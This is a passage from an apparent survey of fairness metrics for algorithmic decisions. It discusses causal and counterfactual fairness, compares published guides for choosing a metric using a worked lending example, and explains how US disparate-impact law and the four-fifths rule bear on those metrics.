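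Those estimates measure a kind of direct effect rather than the total effect, because adjusting for department removes the route through department. In the invented university, the same adjustment would give 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40% for both sexes, although the true total effect is 24 percentage points. The survey states elsewhere that, without confounding, the total effect equals the raw gap whatever the mediators are. Anyone who follows its Berkeley analysis would report that being a woman made no difference to an applicant's chances, when the data show at most that it made no difference within departments.

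Even that weaker conclusion is justified only if no hidden confounder affects both department choice and admission. The statistician William Kruskal raised this objection in an exchange with Bickel published in 1977, using applicants' state of residence as an example. Applicants' preparation could also be a confounder. Suppose that half of the 80 men who apply to Department X are well prepared, but that only well-prepared women apply. The department admits 80% of the well-prepared men, 40% of the other men and 60% of the women. The admission rate is then 60% for each sex, but a well-prepared woman's chance of admission is 20 percentage points lower than a well-prepared man's.

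In *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) worked out what the records can establish when such confounders may exist. If sex affects admission only through department choice, two numbers must add up to no more than 1 for every department. The first is the share of all male applicants who applied to that department and were admitted, or the same share of all female applicants, whichever is larger. The second is the larger of the corresponding shares who applied there and were rejected.

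In the invented university, the sum for Department X is 0.48 + 0.32 = 0.80, so it passes. A department would fail if, for example, 60% of all men applied there and were admitted while 50% of all women applied there and were rejected. A university cannot fail if no department attracts more than half of the men or more than half of the women, so the test detects only extreme discrimination.

Data from Berkeley's six largest departments passed the test with near certainty. Bhadane and colleagues conclude that the fairness of the admissions is "undecidable" from the available data. They also calculate limits on the controlled direct effect. In the invented university, being a woman could change an applicant's chance of entering Department X by −56 to +44 percentage points. The range is wide because the records don't show how the department would have treated people who never applied to it.

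### Counterfactuals and flipped attributes

In symbols, counterfactual fairness requires, for every set of recorded features f, each sex a and each possible prediction y,

P(Ŷ(w) = y | F = f, A = a) = P(Ŷ(m) = y | F = f, A = a)

To test this, the auditor first uses a person's record to estimate hidden background traits that the protected attribute does not affect. The auditor then changes the protected attribute in the causal model and recalculates the person's other features and the prediction.

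Many audits skip most of this and change only the entry for the protected attribute, as Verma and Rubin did with the loan applicants. Several studies also call this simpler test counterfactual fairness. In the admissions example, the university passes it because changing only the sex on each form makes no difference. But the university fails true counterfactual fairness because many of the women would have chosen a different department if they had been men.

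The flipping test can also fail a system that is counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that wants to charge aggressive drivers more. It can't observe aggressiveness, but it knows that aggressive drivers prefer red cars. Members of one ethnic group also like red cars, though they drive no more aggressively than anyone else.

Suppose a driver's liking for red equals their aggressiveness, plus 1 if they belong to that group. A member with an aggressiveness of 2 then has a liking of 3, and an insurer that subtracts the extra point for members recovers the correct value of 2. This pricing is counterfactually fair, because the same driver as a non-member would have had a liking of 2 and paid the same premium. But if an auditor changes only the driver's recorded ethnicity, the insurer no longer subtracts the point and its estimate rises to 3, so the pricing fails the flipping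 test. An insurer that ignores ethnicity and charges by liking for red passes that test but overcharges every member of the group.

Flipping an attribute can still show whether a model uses it directly. But a model that never receives the attribute passes the test automatically, even if it relies heavily on proxies for that attribute. An auditor who runs this test should describe it as attribute flipping and say which features stayed fixed.

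Building a counterfactually fair model takes stronger assumptions. Kusner and colleagues used a survey of 21,790 American law students to predict first-year grades from earlier grades and an entrance exam. They believed that race and sex affected both features, so neither was safe to use directly. In one model, they assumed that a hidden trait, knowledge, affected all the scores, and they used an estimate of it to predict first-year grades. In another, they predicted each earlier score from race and sex alone, then used only the part of the score that race and sex didn't explain to predict first-year grades.

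These models were slightly less accurate. The typical error was 0.918 for the model based on unexplained parts and 0.929 for the one based on knowledge, compared with 0.873 for a model that used everything, including race and sex, and 0.894 for one that left out race and sex. Their errors were therefore about 5% to 6% higher than that of the model that used everything. The researchers checked the ordinary models for counterfactual fairness using counterfactual students generated from their own assumed causal model, so the experiment shows how to apply the method but is not evidence that the students' scores arose in that way.

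### Can race or sex be a cause?

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu object to the causal graphs. Kohler-Hausmann argued in 2019 that race consists partly of social meanings and relations, so it can't be switched while the rest of a person stays the same. In 2020 she and Hu made a similar argument about sex in fair machine learning. If expectations about which departments women choose are part of what it means to be a woman in a given society, they are not a separate effect of sex, and a graph with an arrow from sex to department choice misdescribes the relationship. It would also make no sense to change sex while holding those expectations fixed.

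Kusner and colleagues consider it "counterproductive" to claim that race and sex cannot be causes. They treat an intervention on race as shorthand for many narrower interventions, each of which might be possible even if nobody could carry them all out together. For example, researchers have already randomized the names on job applications, which changes the race an employer perceives. Kilbertus and colleagues consider interventions on race or gender hard to conceive, so they define discrimination through proxies such as names or the languages people speak at home.

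These replies work best for direct discrimination. An experiment with names shows how employers respond to a perceived race without a theory of how the applicant's life would have differed had they been of another race. Counterfactual fairness needs such a theory because it recalculates schooling, work experience and everything else the attribute may have affected. The objection to it is therefore much stronger.

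### Different models, different verdicts

Even people who accept race and sex as causes may disagree about the causal model. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions behind counterfactuals are generally impossible to test, even with experiments on every variable, because infinitely many models fit the same results. They recommend treating the model as provisional. If several models are plausible, a developer can try to make the system approximately fair under all of them.

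A disagreement about disability shows how much counterfactual fairness depends on the assumed causal model. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) imagined a law school applicant whose disability halves the time she can study, but who still gets good marks. They argued that a counterfactually fair model could treat her as an average applicant without the disability, when she is clearly exceptional. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replied that a different causal model avoids this problem. Suppose she and a man without the disability both score 150. If the model assumes that the disability lowers anyone's score by 15 points, she would have scored 165 without it and he would have scored 135 with it. A prediction based on the average of each person's actual and hypothetical scores gives her 157.5 and him 142.5.

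Both versions use the same definition but different causal assumptions, and those assumptions determine whether she gets any credit for her achievement. Saying that a system is counterfactually fair therefore means little unless the developer also publishes the causal model.

### Is counterfactual fairness just statistical parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that this causal modelling achieves little. They offered two proofs. The first is that a counterfactually fair model always satisfies statistical parity, because it bases its predictions on hidden traits that are independent of the protected attribute. The second is that anyone can turn a model that satisfies statistical parity into a counterfactually fair one by declaring its prediction to be the hidden trait. In their experiments, two simple methods for achieving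 statistical parity did better than three existing methods for counterfactual fairness.

Silva, one of the researchers who proposed counterfactual fairness, accepts the first proof only for a special case. It fails if a model uses features that are statistically related to the protected attribute but not caused by it, or if the definition permits some routes, such as department choice. He rejects the second proof because calling a number "the hidden trait" doesn't make it a cause.

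His counterexample is a model that scores people by how many standard deviations they are above or below their own group's average. If the scores are normally distributed, each group gets the same distribution of predictions, so statistical parity holds. If the scores people get as women are perfectly correlated with the scores they would get as men, a woman one standard deviation above the women's average would also be one standard deviation above the men's average as a man. If the correlation is only 0.5, her expected score as a man would be only half a standard deviation above the men's average. The model is counterfactually fair only in the first case, and no data can reveal the correlation, because nobody has both scores.

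Silva is right that statistical parity and counterfactual fairness are not equivalent. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that a system with statistical parity can fail counterfactual fairness when someone else has specified the causal model, and that their result assumes they can choose it. Their second proof shows that an organisation free to invent its causal model can make any system with statistical parity look counterfactually fair. An independent expert should therefore review the causal model.

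Where the assumptions of their first result hold, as they do in the admissions example, a gap in acceptance rates is enough to show that a system isn't counterfactually fair, so an auditor can skip the modelling. Bhadane and colleagues confirm that plain counterfactual fairness implies statistical parity in the Berkeley case, even with a hidden confounder between department choice and admission. Someone who considers department choice a legitimate reason for a gap therefore needs another definition, such as the path-dependent version of counterfactual fairness that Kusner and colleagues offer.

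### What happens when a causal definition guides decisions

Nilforoshan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* that policies required to satisfy a causal definition of fairness are almost always strongly Pareto dominated, which means that there is another feasible policy that every stakeholder they consider would prefer. In college admissions, the stakeholders all value academic preparation and diversity, but in different proportions. For example, one policy might admit 50 well-prepared students, 15 of them from a minority, when another could admit 55, including 18 from the minority. All the stakeholders would prefer the second policy. Under one prominent causal definition, the college would have to give every applicant the same chance of admission, whatever their qualifications.

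The proof is a strong reason not to impose these definitions as strict rules. But it is based on the results of policies, and some people think a college should not let an applicant's race affect a decision even if everyone would prefer the results of doing so. The proof is also not a reason to avoid using a causal metric to investigate a gap, as Bickel and his colleagues did at Berkeley.

Silva also warns that a counterfactually fair lending model may harm some of the people it is meant to help. The model may rate a business owner as a good risk by disregarding the effects of prejudice, but prejudiced customers may still stay away. The owner could then be left with a debt and a failed business. To reduce this risk, Silva suggests using an ordinary prediction to screen out extreme cases, and public or charitable funds to share the cost of failure.

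### When to use a causal metric

Causal reasoning often leads back to an observational metric. If there are no confounders and no legitimate mediators, the total effect equals the gap in acceptance rates, so Makhlouf and colleagues consider causal inference unnecessary. If there is a legitimate mediator but no hidden confounder, Bhadane and colleagues show that several causal definitions lead to the same test, conditional statistical parity, which checks whether men and women in the same department have equal admission rates. The causal graph is still useful because it shows why an auditor should compare people within departments.

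A causal estimate is worth the extra work when an observed confounder distorts the comparison, as in the teacher example, or when only some causal routes to the decision are legitimate. It also suits a complaint of disparate treatment, which alleges that a protected attribute caused a decision. Makhlouf and colleagues again recommend individual metrics where an organisation might manipulate group averages, but few auditors will have a causal model detailed enough to compute the individual metrics that are causal.

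The result of a causal metric can depend on the estimation method as well as the causal graph. Makhlouf and colleagues applied seven estimators to data on German loan applicants. One of them, which matches similar people across groups, estimated a gap of 17 percentage points against men, while the raw comparison pointed to discrimination against women. An auditor should try more than one estimator and more than one plausible graph, and report any that reverse the result.

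## Using a published selection guide

Choosing a metric requires deciding, among other things, whether to trust the label, which error is worse, and whether the threshold will change. Published selection guides arrange these decisions as a series of questions that leads to one metric or a short list. The most detailed guide, the main survey by Makhlouf and colleagues, combines thirteen criteria with a decision diagram. Their second survey has a separate diagram for nineteen causal definitions of fairness.

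### Thirteen criteria

Makhlouf and colleagues took their criteria from known types of bias, the metrics' formulas and discrimination law. Recall, which appears in the fifth criterion, is another name for the true positive rate.

| Criterion | Question for the user | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | Can someone observe the correct outcome, as with a blood test? | If so, a warning against statistical parity |
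| Base rates | Do the groups have the same share of positive labels? | If not, statistical parity can mislead |
| Reliability of the label | If people decided the labels, were they free of prejudice? | If not, statistical parity |
| Explanatory variables | Does a legitimate factor, such as education, explain the gap? | If so, conditional statistical parity |
| Precision or recall | Is it more important that positive predictions are right, or that the model finds the positives? | Predictive parity for precision, equal opportunity for recall |
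| Type of error | Are false positives or false negatives worse? | False positives rule out equal opportunity, and false negatives rule out relying on predictive parity |
| Cost of errors | Are errors grave, like a wrongful imprisonment, or mild, like a useless product recommendation? | Very costly gaps can justify requiring several metrics at once |
| Threshold | Is it fixed, or does it move? | Calibration if it moves |
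| Intersectionality | Might a combination of traits put people at a disadvantage? | Individual metrics |
| Masking | Might someone manipulate the group figures on purpose? | Individual metrics |
| Source of bias | Where did bias probably enter? | Individual metrics if the data under-represent a group, statistical parity if past discrimination shaped the data |
| Legal framework | Does the complaint concern the use of the protected attribute, or unequal results? | Causal metrics for the use of the attribute |
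| Regulations and standards | Does a law or policy require balanced acceptance? | Statistical parity |

Makhlouf and colleagues think users can normally answer these questions without expertise in the field. That is hard to reconcile with their view that identifying the sources of bias takes a deep understanding of the application, and that these sources are usually found only after the model has made its predictions. The criteria also differ in how much they affect the result. A table at the end of the survey rates every definition against the criteria, but it has no column for base rates or the cost of errors.

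### Following the diagram

The diagram has four kinds of node. At a decision node, the user answers a question about one or more criteria. A recommended node shows a definition that suits the answers so far. A warning node lists definitions to avoid on the rest of the branch, and a must-not node lists definitions that are unacceptable there. The user can safely apply any definition that has neither a warning nor a must-not node along the path.

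Makhlouf and colleagues use predictive parity to show how this works. A user reaches it by giving these answers:

1. The complaint concerns unequal results, not the use of the protected attribute.
2. Intersectional discrimination and masking are unlikely, and nothing suggests that the data under-represent a group.
3. No law or standard requires balanced acceptance.
4. The ground truth is available or the label is reliable, and neither past discrimination nor faulty measurement is likely to have distorted the data.
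5. Fairness depends more on precision than on recall.
6. The threshold is fixed.
7. False positives matter more than false negatives.

The same path has a warning against statistical parity, which can mislead when the labels are sound. It has must-not nodes for equal opportunity, which ignores false positives, and for negative predictive parity. It has no warning against individual metrics, so the user can apply them too.

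Many users will leave this path before they consider errors. For example, an employer whose labels record the decisions of prejudiced managers would leave at step 4, where the guide recommends statistical parity.

For users who reach it, step 5 can decide the outcome. Someone who thinks jailing a harmless person is the worst thing a court can do might well choose precision at step 5 and false positives at step 7, and arrive at predictive parity. Northpointe used predictive parity to defend COMPAS, despite the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica had found. Predictive equality exposes that gap, and Makhlouf and colleagues consider it acceptable for criminal risk. But in their table they recommend it when recall matters most and warn against it when precision does. A user would have to choose recall to reach it, and few people would associate recall with protecting the innocent.

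### Advice for eight scenarios

Makhlouf and colleagues also discuss particular uses of prediction throughout the survey. The table lists their main recommendations. Under New York's stop-and-frisk policy, police officers stopped and searched people in the street.

| Scenario | Recommended metric | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Equal opportunity | Rejecting a qualified applicant is the more serious error |
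| | Statistical parity | A law or policy may require balanced hiring |
| Firing | Predictive parity or predictive equality | Dismissing a good employee is worse than keeping a weak one |
| Loans | Equal opportunity | As many deserving applicants as possible should get loans |
| | Calibration | Lenders move the threshold when the economy changes |
| | Predictive parity | Nobody sees whether refused applicants would have repaid |
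| Criminal risk | Predictive equality | Jailing an innocent person is worse than releasing a guilty one |
| | Statistical parity | Heavier policing inflates the arrest records of minorities |
| Face recognition in investigations | Predictive equality | A false match makes a suspect of an innocent person |
| Disease prediction | Equalized odds | A medical test can establish the truth |
| | Predictive parity | Fairness depends on precision |
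| Child maltreatment | Predictive parity | A positive prediction can put a child in foster care |
| | Calibration | The threshold depends on the number of foster places |
| Stop-and-frisk | Equalized odds | A search shows whether the person was carrying anything illegal |

The survey gives only one line of reasoning for choosing a metric in firing, face recognition and stop-and-frisk. For the other five cases, the metric depends on which passage a reader consults.

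### Checking the advice against itself

The three recommendations for loans are inconsistent with each other. The path to predictive parity requires emphasizing precision and using a fixed threshold, but Makhlouf and colleagues describe lending as sensitive to recall, with a threshold that changes. They depart from the path because refused applicants' outcomes are missing, so the bank cannot calculate a true positive rate.

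A lack of outcome data for refused applicants is a good reason to calculate predictive parity, but it doesn't make predictive parity the right standard of fairness. A creditworthy applicant whom the bank refused has a complaint about equal opportunity, whether or not the bank has the data to investigate it. A bank that reports predictive parity for lack of data should say so and estimate the missing outcomes, for example by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse.

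The argument from missing outcomes also works only if repayment counts as the positive outcome. In an example about treatment equality, Makhlouf and colleagues treat default as positive, so precision becomes the figure the bank can't calculate.

The survey gives two views of which error is worse when predicting child maltreatment. Each suits a different intervention, so they lead to different metrics. Predictive parity makes sense if a positive prediction leads to foster care. If the prediction leads to a home visit instead, missed cases matter more, and by the survey's rule predictive parity isn't sufficient because it ignores false negatives.

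Biased labels are a further difficulty. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, people report non-white families to the child abuse hotline at a much higher rate than white families. A user who concludes that the records are unreliable would arrive at statistical parity. But according to a footnote in the survey, equal rates of positive predictions are "meaningless" for child maltreatment, presumably because the children's actual risk matters more than balance between groups. The survey has no recommendation for cases where the labels are biased and parity makes no sense. As with the health care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, the best response may be to find a better label.

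Makhlouf and colleagues recommend equalized odds for disease prediction, but they also list disease prediction among the scenarios that are sensitive to precision, for which they advise against equalized odds in their table. The term "disease prediction" covers different situations. A positive result on a screening test usually leads to another test, so missing a sick patient is the greater danger. When a positive result leads straight to surgery, precision matters more.

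The advice on stop-and-frisk has a different flaw. Police learn whether someone is carrying anything illegal only if they search that person, so they can't calculate true or false positive rates. They can calculate the share of searches that find something, which is the precision of the decision to search. The argument for predictive parity in loans therefore applies equally well to stop-and-frisk.

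The summary table is also inconsistent with the text. Makhlouf and colleagues recommend statistical parity in the text when faulty measurement has made the data unreliable, but in the table they give it a warning under measurement bias.

Makhlouf and colleagues warn readers not to interpret the diagram "very categorically". They acknowledge that choosing between precision and recall is often hard, and that biased measurements make the whole diagram harder to follow. They considered marking one branch as the default for unclear cases, but thought this would often lead to a poor choice. A user who is unsure at a decision node can instead follow both branches. Someone who knows the setting needs to resolve the doubt only if the branches end in different metrics.

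### Barr's flowchart

Barr and colleagues built on this survey to produce a flowchart with twelve criteria. The flowchart covers only observational metrics. They kept the questions about equity requirements, thresholds, base rates, precision and recall, and types of error. They added others, such as whether the model produces scores or yes-or-no answers and whether the data contain equal numbers of positive and negative outcomes. They left out the legal framework, intersectionality and masking.

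The guide gives three examples. For a system that evaluates CVs, the flowchart leads to statistical parity because most jurisdictions have equity requirements. For a spam filter that may treat political parties differently, it leads to equal accuracy. For a system that predicts prisoners' risk of reoffending, it leads to a comparison of AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person with a positive label scores higher than a randomly chosen person with a negative label.

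The third example shows a weakness in how the flowchart handles biased data. Barr and colleagues advise against individual metrics when the data may be biased, and prefer group metrics because these compare predictions with actual outcomes. But if the recorded outcomes are biased, the comparison is biased too. Barr and colleagues suspect bias in this example because police arrest members of some groups more readily, yet AUC is calculated as if the recorded outcomes were correct. Makhlouf and colleagues give the sounder advice to avoid metrics that use a suspect label.

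AUC also measures only how well the scores rank people within each group. If a court added the same amount to every Black defendant's score, their ranking and AUC would stay the same, but more of them would cross the threshold for high risk.

Barr and colleagues admit that their flowchart may be too prescriptive in some cases. Most of the research they reviewed came from Western countries, so they also caution against applying the flowchart in other cultures without advice from people in those cultures.

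### The Aequitas fairness tree

*Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) presented a free software toolkit for auditing models. Before releasing it, the team asked data scientists and policymakers to try it on real projects. Both groups complained that there were too many metrics and no guidance on how to relate them to the problem they were working on, so the team designed a "fairness tree" with the help of policymakers.

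In the guide, the choice of metric depends on what happens to the people the model selects. If the intervention could hurt them, as with a housing inspection that leads to fines, the auditor should compare false positives. If it helps them, as with housing assistance, the auditor should compare false negatives. Whether an intervention hurts or helps people is easier to answer than a question about precision and recall, because it concerns the intervention rather than the statistics.

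But the rule allows two ways to measure each type of error. For false positives, an auditor can compare either false positive rates or false discovery rates (the share of positive predictions that are wrong). In the COMPAS dispute, ProPublica compared false positive rates, while Northpointe in effect compared false discovery rates. The rule therefore doesn't settle their dispute, though it does exclude statistical parity and equal opportunity.

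### The Fairness Compass

In *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI*, Ruf and Detyniecki (2021) propose a decision tree called the Fairness Compass. They developed it at the insurance company AXA, and their main example is detecting fraudulent claims.

The first question in the tree is whether a law or policy aims to help an underprivileged group. If so, the user must choose between equal numbers and equal proportions, which is statistical parity. If ten women and two men apply for a job, inviting two of each achieves equal numbers, while inviting five women and one man achieves equal proportions.

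If there is no such policy, the user considers whether the groups' base rates differ and whether the metric should reflect the difference. Ruf and Detyniecki give two examples. A diagnostic system for breast cancer should take into account that 99% of cases occur in women. A college, however, may attribute a gap in exam results between ethnic groups to unequal opportunities and decide to treat the groups as equal. Friedler and colleagues described the same disagreement about the world, and asking about it separately makes it harder to overlook. The remaining questions concern the reliability of the labels, legitimate explanations for a gap, precision and recall, whether the system produces scores or decisions, and types of error.

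Like Saleiro and colleagues, Ruf and Detyniecki say that precision usually matters more when a positive prediction leads to punishment, and recall when it leads to help. They note that other people could reach a different result for the paper's fraud example, and they don't claim that the tree yields one correct answer.

### Buijsman's appeal to justice

Users of a decision tree still have to decide how to answer its questions. Buijsman (2023), in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, argues that they therefore need a theory of justice, and uses that of the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls held that inequalities in wealth and position are acceptable only if they benefit the worst-off members of society and everyone has a fair chance to reach the better positions.

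Buijsman derives two rules from this. For access to jobs and education, where fair opportunity matters most, he favours statistical parity or its conditional version. For most other decisions, he recommends the metric that tracks the outcome with the greatest effect on people's welfare. In medical diagnosis, he expects a missed disease to do more harm than a false alarm, at least when doctors confirm the result before treatment, so he favours equal false negative rates. In lending, he thinks the most harmful outcome is a loan that the borrower can't repay, so he favours equal false positive rates, where a positive means a prediction that the borrower will repay.

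Buijsman's evidence on lending comes from simulations. Liu and colleagues (2018) found that requiring statistical parity can leave a disadvantaged group worse off, because more of its members get loans they can't afford. Zou and Khern-am-nuai (2022) trained a model on mortgage applications and applied a method to make it fairer. The number of approved Black applicants rose from 4,722 to 12,494, but their average loan fell from $258,280 to $163,820, and the false positive rate for all applicants rose by 362%. Buijsman thinks it plausible that the change harmed Black applicants overall, but this is a guess because the study didn't report how many of them would have defaulted.

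Buijsman's theory gives a better reason for choosing a metric than most guides do, but it doesn't quite support the metric he chooses. Rawls's principle concerns how well off the worst-off are, whereas equalizing false positive rates only closes a gap between groups. A lender could do that by making more bad loans to the group that now gets fewer of them. Buijsman accepts that reducing false positives is only a starting point and that the net effect on the group should decide. An auditor who follows him should therefore estimate that effect directly, as well as comparing rates.

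Buijsman is less impressed by two other ethical methods. Lee and colleagues (2021) set out six steps for measuring the trade-offs between an organisation's goals, but offer little help in choosing between them. Loi and Christen (2021) score each model on six moral principles and weight the scores by how likely each principle is to be true. He objects that choosing those weights may be harder than deciding which error is worse in a particular case.

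### Looking for metrics that agree

A statistical approach is to group metrics that tend to give the same result and use one from each group. Barr and colleagues report that Anahideh and colleagues (2022) simulated the correlations between metrics for a given setting and used them to pick a small, varied subset. This can shorten an audit report, but Barr and colleagues object that two metrics can agree and both be inappropriate.

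The agreement may also come from the data rather than the metrics. In Ruf and Detyniecki's insurance example, a third of the men's claims and a third of the women's are fraudulent. Once they adjust the model so that its positive and negative predictions are equally reliable for both sexes, the acceptance rates and error rates match too. If the base rates differed, these metrics would conflict, as they did for COMPAS. An auditor who drops a metric as redundant should therefore check it again when the population changes.

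### One lending case, five guides

A made-up lending case shows how far the guides agree. A bank has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. Its model gives each applicant one of three scores, and the bank approves only those who score 0.9. Repayment is the positive outcome.

| Score | Group A: applicants | Group A: would repay | Group B: applicants | Group B: would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
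| 0.9 (approved) | 50 | 45 | 20 | 18 |
| 0.4 (refused) | 25 | 10 | 30 | 12 |
| 0.2 (refused) | 25 | 5 | 50 | 10 |

The next table applies the guides, using any answers about loans that they include. For Barr's flowchart, the table assumes that the bank suspects bias in its data and that no equity requirement applies.

| Guide | Answer that leads to the metric | Metric | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
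| Makhlouf and colleagues | Recall matters most | Equal opportunity (true positive rate) | 75% | 45% |
| Makhlouf and colleagues | The threshold moves | Calibration | Holds | Holds |
| Makhlouf and colleagues | Refused applicants' outcomes are missing | Predictive parity (precision) | 90% | 90% |
| Barr and colleagues | The threshold moves and recall matters most | AUC | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Saleiro and colleagues | A loan helps the applicant | False negative rate | 25% | 55% |
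| Saleiro and colleagues | A loan helps the applicant | Share of refused applicants who would have repaid | 30% | 27.5% |
| Ruf and Detyniecki | Recall matters most and the bank uses scores | Balance (average score of those who would repay) | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Buijsman | Unaffordable loans do the most harm | Predictive equality (false positive rate) | 12.5% | 3.3% |

Three of the guides lead to statistical parity if a law or policy requires balanced approvals, and all three treat lending as a case in which recall matters most. The bank fails statistical parity because it approves 50% of group A and 20% of group B.

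After that, they differ in whether they assess scores or decisions. Equal opportunity compares the bank's decisions and shows a gap of 30 percentage points. AUC and balance both compare scores: AUC measures how well the model ranks applicants within a group, and balance measures how high the scores are. Saleiro and colleagues suggest accepting a ratio between groups from 0.8 to 1.25, inclusive. By that standard, the bank passes on AUC (0.92) and fails on balance (0.76).

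The fairness tree's rule gives opposite results depending on whether the auditor measures errors as a share of creditworthy applicants or of refused applicants. The false negative rate is 2.2 times as high in group B as in group A, but a refused applicant in group B is slightly less likely to have been creditworthy. The rule does have the advantage that its result doesn't depend on whether the bank codes repayment or default as positive. If default is positive, refusal becomes a harmful intervention and the auditor compares false positives, which are the same creditworthy applicants who were refused.

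The guides also differ on missing outcomes. Buijsman assumes that the bank eventually learns who defaults, but this is true only of people who got a loan. Of the metrics the guides lead to, the bank's records can therefore be used to calculate only precision and a partial check of calibration among approved applicants. In this case, the repayment records show no gap between the groups, because 90% of approved applicants repay in both.

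The deepest disagreement is about which error harms applicants more. Suppose the bank lowers group B's threshold to 0.4, leaving aside whether that would be legal.

| | Group A | Group B now | Group B after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 75% | 45% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 12.5% | 3.3% | 33.3% |
| Precision | 90% | 90% | 60% |

This change satisfies both statistical parity and equal opportunity. It also raises the number of defaults in group B from two to 20 and gives that group a much higher false positive rate than the other group. An auditor worried about creditworthy people being refused would welcome the change, while one who shares Buijsman's concern about unaffordable loans would probably oppose it.

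The change gives group B 12 more loans that its members repay and 18 more that they don't. On average, it helps the group only if a default harms a borrower less than two-thirds as much as a repaid loan helps one. That might be true of a small loan with no penalty for default, but probably not of a mortgage, where a borrower can lose a home. None of the guides gives the actual ratio of harm to benefit, so the bank would have to find it out from its own borrowers before choosing between the metrics.

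The guides can still help the bank explain its choice. The online version of the Fairness Compass lets users record a reason for each answer, and *Explaining how your AI system is fair* (2021) recommends showing the same decision tree to the people who use the system. A refused applicant could then see that the bank chose its metric because it considers defaults more harmful than refusals, and could dispute that judgement.

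## What the law asks of the metric

Two questions in the guide by Makhlouf and colleagues are about law: what kind of discrimination a complaint alleges, and whether a rule requires balanced acceptance. Few laws name a fairness metric, and those that do rarely set a figure that a system must reach. The law mostly affects what a metric can help to prove and what an organisation may do to improve its score on that metric.

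### Treatment and impact in US law

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, in which someone makes a decision because of a person's protected attribute, from disparate impact, in which a neutral practice excludes one group more than another without good reason. Disparate impact comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A power company required a high-school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with doing the jobs well, and both disadvantaged Black workers and applicants more than others. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that the requirements violated Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, regardless of the company's intent.

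Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. A claim now has three steps, which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel sets out in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). Different metrics are relevant to each step.

| Legal question | Metrics that can serve as evidence |
|---|---|
| Treatment: did the protected attribute cause the decision? | Attribute flipping and causal metrics, with group gaps as supporting evidence |
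| Impact, step 1: does a particular practice cause a gap between groups? | Ratio of acceptance rates, with a test of statistical significance |
| Impact, step 2: is the practice related to the job and consistent with business necessity? | How well scores predict job performance, overall and in each group |
| Impact, step 3: has the employer refused an equally effective practice with a smaller gap? | Accuracy and acceptance rates of competing models, side by side |

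Makhlouf and colleagues consider causal metrics the most reliable for assessing disparate treatment. But they define disparate treatment too broadly, as any decision that uses the protected attribute "directly or indirectly". A model that relies on postcodes usually raises a question of disparate impact instead, unless the employer chose postcodes to exclude a group.

Disparate impact has its own causal requirement, which concerns the practice rather than the person. In *Wards Cove* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that the cannery jobs went mostly to nonwhite workers and the other jobs mostly to white ones. The Supreme Court required them to identify the hiring practice that produced the difference. Someone who challenges a screening model should therefore compare how different groups of applicants fare at the stage where the employer uses it, which is stronger evidence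 than the make-up of the workforce.

Researchers call unequal error rates "disparate mistreatment", which no legal framework supports, according to Makhlouf and colleagues. Unequal error rates can still matter at the second step, because an employer will find it harder to defend a test that predicts performance badly for one group.

### The four-fifths rule

For the first step, federal agencies have long used a rough test from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. They generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). If an employer accepts 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio is 0.30/0.50 = 0.6, which is below 0.8 and so counts as evidence of adverse impact.

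The agency's guidelines divide one acceptance rate by the other. A low ratio does not by itself make a practice illegal, because the employer can reply to that evidence at the second step. Makhlouf and colleagues get both points wrong when they state that, under the guidelines, a difference in acceptance above 20% is illegal. Subtracting the rates instead of dividing them matters most when few people succeed, because a gap of a few percentage points can then mean a very low ratio.

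The four-fifths rule has exceptions in both directions. For the twelve job applicants of earlier sections, the ratio is 0.40/0.57 = 0.70, but one more acceptance would put the women ahead. Under the Guidelines, a large difference may not count if it rests on small numbers and isn't statistically significant. Now suppose a firm screens 10,000 men and 10,000 women and accepts 50% and 45%. The ratio is 0.9, above the four-fifths threshold, but the gap is about seven times its standard error, far too large for chance to explain. In *Select Issues* (2023), its guidance on hiring algorithms, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb" and suggested that employers ask vendors whether they had also tested for significance.

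The ratio also depends on whether one counts acceptances or rejections. If a firm accepts 90% of men and 80% of women, the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.89, which passes the four-fifths rule, although the firm rejects women twice as often as men.

### When improving the metric is a legal risk

Recording a protected attribute to calculate a metric is usually lawful, but using it to decide about individuals may not be. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cut-offs, by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Setting a separate threshold for each group is the standard technical way to equalize acceptance or error rates, and an American employer that did this with a hiring model would probably break this rule.

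Discarding a result can be unlawful too. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better and the city feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have lost such a claim.

Developers most often do something between these cases, comparing several candidate models and picking one with a smaller gap. The EEOC's 2023 guidance allowed this while a tool was still in development, and warned that an employer that passed over a less discriminatory algorithm might be liable. The Office of Legal Counsel now takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that even a race-neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance.

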